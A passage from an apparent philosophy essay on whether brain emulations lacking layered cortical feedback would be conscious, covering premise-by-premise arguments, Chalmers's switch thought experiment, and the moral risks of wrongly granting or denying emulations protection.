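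1. People see an image only when higher visual areas influence the earlier areas that activated them.
2. *This influence is itself what makes the difference, and not something that usually accompanies it.*
3. What makes the difference in people also makes the difference in an emulation.
4. Therefore, an emulation without this influence does not see.

Masking and anaesthesia provide some evidence for the first premise, although people may see the gist of a scene without recurrence. They provide much less evidence for the second, because they also shorten or weaken activity in other ways. Pelczar would reject the argument, since he thinks a system without the loops can have the same experiences if its inputs and outputs are the same.

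The two-input requirement needs a claim about the mechanism:

1. An emulation sees only if its feedback has the effect that makes feedback important for experience in people.
2. In people, feedback has this effect by changing how cells respond to feedforward input, in a way that simple addition cannot match.
3. *Only cells that receive the two inputs separately can produce this effect.*
4. Therefore, an emulation's cells must receive the two inputs separately.

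The loss of coupling under anaesthesia makes the second premise reasonable, at least for some cells. The third premise is doubtful as a general claim, because a circuit of simpler cells might produce the same effect with the help of inhibition. It is more convincing when applied to copying a particular brain, because that brain's connections suit cells with tufts.

The argument for the layer requirement needs an even stronger claim:

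1. An emulation sees only if its feedback has the effect that makes feedback important for experience in people.
2. This effect depends on which part of the cell receives the feedback.
3. *Feedback cannot reach the right part of the cell, or anything equivalent to it, unless it ends in the right layer.*
4. Therefore, an emulation must reproduce the layers in which feedback ends.

The third premise is false for software, because a program can send a signal to a simulated tuft without giving the tuft a depth. It may also be false for some living brains, if feedback in reeler mice still reaches the misplaced tufts. A defender could stop appealing to the effects of feedback and claim instead that the layers matter for experience even when they don't affect what any cell does. The case of the rerouted cell challenges this claim without refuting it. The defender would have to explain how experience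 could disappear while everything the person thinks and says about it stays the same.

### Conscious at all, or conscious in the same way?

Chalmers uses a second thought experiment to address whether an emulation's experiences could differ from the original person's. In it, surgeons install a backup circuit of chips beside part of someone's visual system, with a switch between the two. The circuits do the same job, but by assumption the neurons produce an experience of red and the chips produce an experience of blue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. The person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way.

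In 1995, Chalmers found this even harder to believe than fading experience, but according to Mogensen, he now considers the fading argument stronger. Chalmers acknowledges that the switch cannot rule out some possibilities, such as differences too slight for anyone to notice or changes that come from running the whole system at a different speed.

Suppose the switch controls where feedback reaches the cells of V1. In one position, feedback goes to the tufts, and in the other it goes through the surgeon's devices. If the devices preserve the cells' whole output, Chalmers's argument implies that the person's experience stays the same. But if the second position sends feedback directly to the cell bodies, the cells will fire differently, and the person might report a change such as the fainter edge described earlier.

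A difference in what an emulation experiences is much easier to investigate than a complete absence of experience, because it should affect what the emulation can distinguish and report. Chalmers gives the example of dogs, whose limited experience of colour goes with a limited ability to tell colours apart. If an emulation made unusual mistakes with illusory outlines, that would be evidence that it saw them differently from the original person, but not that it saw nothing, since colour-blind people also fail some visual tests and are still conscious.

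How much such differences matter depends on what the emulation is for. A slightly fainter outline would hardly matter to someone who hoped to survive as an emulation. Mandelbaum is more worried about temperament. If a calm, patient person's emulation were constantly agitated because its programmers had left out the relevant chemistry, it could be fully conscious but a poor continuation of that person.

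### The moral risks of a mistake

Suppose a laboratory emulates a person but, to save computing power, merges the feedback that ended in layer 1 of the person's cortex with each cell's other input. If the laboratory wrongly decides that the emulation isn't conscious, the emulation might suffer in drug trials while staff dismiss its complaints as empty output. Anders Sandberg points out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can also be copied, stopped, deleted and restored from backups. One wrong decision could therefore affect thousands of copies.

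The opposite mistake, treating an emulation that feels nothing as conscious, could also do great harm. In an emergency, a hospital might divert electricity from patients to such emulations. Someone who expects to wake up as an emulation might agree to a scan that destroys their brain. If the emulation had no experiences, that person would have died, and the emulation's cheerful reports would encourage others to do the same.

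Lamme's theory concerns sensory experience, so it does not by itself settle an emulation's moral status. An emulation that saw nothing might still suffer, as a blind person can. Anyone who argues that an emulation without layered feedback cannot suffer would need to show that pain and fear also require it.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. They count conscious experience as psychological. A being's architecture matters only if it affects these properties. On this view, missing layers are a reason to deny an emulation protection only if they deprive it of experience or some other relevant capacity.

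Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, says the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that would have to give a mouse pain relief during a procedure should give an emulated mouse something equivalent. The analogy weakens as the emulation becomes less like the animal, but leaving out the cortical layers seems a poor reason to abandon it. Reeler mice have disordered cortical layers, and it would be strange for an ethics committee to withdraw protection from them for that reason.

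In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly argues that if there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, people should take precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for certainty. Campero and colleagues also think that digital consciousness deserves attention as long as the objections to it are not conclusive.

A simple calculation illustrates what proportion might mean. Let p be the probability that the emulation is conscious, H the harm that a precaution would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if

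pH > C.

With invented values of p = 0.1 and H = 100, a precaution with a burden of 2 is worth taking, but one with a burden of 50 is not. Keeping a backup instead of deleting an emulation might be worth the burden, while giving every copy full legal rights might not be. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to judge which precautions are proportionate, rather than leaving the decision to a formula.

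The arguments above give developers little reason to expect that deliberately removing layered feedback would create a test subject that behaves like a person but cannot suffer. If the program still kept the two inputs separate, the emulation would meet both of the better-supported requirements. Even if it added them together, the emulation would still have loops, which might be enough for consciousness on the permissive reading of Lamme's theory.
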